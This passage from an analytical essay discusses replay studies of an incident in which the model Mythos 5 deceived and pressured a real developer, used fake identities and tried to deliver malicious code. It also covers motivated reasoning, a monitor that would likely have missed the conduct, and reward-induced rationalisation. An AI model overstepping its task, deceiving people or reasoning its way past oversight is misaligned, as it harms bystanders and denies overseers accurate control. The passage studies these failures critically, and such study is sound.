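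The developer wasn't Mythos 5's overseer and gave it no ratings, but the model needed his approval to reach its goal and tried to get that approval by deceiving and pressuring him.

### Knowing that someone would object

To find out what Mythos 5 had understood, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed language that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

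With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

So an explicit prohibition stopped the model most of the time. Giving it facts from which it could infer the prohibition had no visible effect, even though it made the inference when asked. Christiano's argument needs the agent to act on an objection it has inferred, because an overseer who hasn't noticed the manipulation can't tell it to stop.

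Other models showed a similar gap, though its size depended on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

The models' reasoning suggests how the gap arises. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. When Mythos 5 was asked whether the developer was real, it cited a file in his project as a sign that he wasn't in 90% of its answers. The file contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 also argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the developer must be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found no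 clearly invalid arguments that he was real. They call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning shaped by a convenient conclusion.

They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish tasks, whether or not the evidence supported those conclusions, but call their evidence for this indirect. An experiment by Khursheed and colleagues makes the explanation more plausible. When they rewarded models for doing something forbidden, the models began to produce arguments that it was allowed.

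Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 varied scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tools' results were fabricated, so its figure is hard to interpret. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to create an account. Several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. An overseer who saw only that no attack had happened couldn't have told these models apart, though a model that mostly cited obstacles would presumably attack more often when attacking was easier.

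### From predicting an objection to refraining

Christiano infers that an agent will refrain from an action if it can predict that its overseer would object. Arthur's decision rule guarantees this, but nothing guarantees it for a language model. Training can make a model good at judging actions when asked, and good at finishing tasks, without making it apply that judgment during the tasks. The replay therefore undermines the assumption that a trained model will choose its actions by predicting objections, though it leaves Christiano's claim about prediction mostly intact.

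So if the water adviser answers a question about manipulation well, that is poor evidence that its reports are sound. It might correctly explain why burying the overruns misleads people, then put the overruns in an annex because officials expect historical data there.

Developers could try to supply the missing step themselves by asking a separate copy of the model, before the adviser sent a report, whether the official would object if she understood it. They could block the report if the copy said yes. The copy probably shouldn't have spent long on the task itself. When Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, they found that as the task went on, it became more likely to say the developer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. A copy that had spent hours arguing for the reservoir might likewise find the annex reasonable.

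An outside monitor can also miss problems. Järviniemi and colleagues report that, in a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In an analysis of separate incidents that September, Anthropic said it had seen milder forms of both faults before.

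Newer Claude models attacked far less in the replays. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test.

### Rules, judgement and convenient facts

These findings expose a weakness in the constitution's main safeguard. Anthropic wants Claude's support for oversight to hold even if Claude becomes convinced that ethics requires otherwise. That protects against a model which decides that breaking the rule is right. But Mythos 5 mostly argued that its targets weren't real people, in which case attacking them would break no rule. An adviser could reason the same way about manipulation, deciding that opening with the drought was good writing. This would be easier to argue, because even philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

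Anthropic acknowledges that firm rules make violations easier to identify and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. It recommends such rules where mistakes have severe consequences or where individual judgement may not be robust enough. Motivated reasoning is a good reason to doubt a model's judgement, so by this standard there is a case for stricter rules about how Claude may influence its overseers. The rule "Put all costs in the same units" leaves less room for excuses than "don't mislead". Yet the model that Khursheed and colleagues trained on bare rules produced excuses as readily as the others, and a rule about units doesn't address the annex.

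The behavior that later training rewards may matter more than how the principles are written. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded following the constitution alongside the programming tasks, but only on short questions, and this didn't reduce the cheating. They suggest this might work better on longer tasks like the ones where the cheating happened. For the water adviser, that would mean judging its actual reports against the constitution, and the judge would have to notice what was in the annex.
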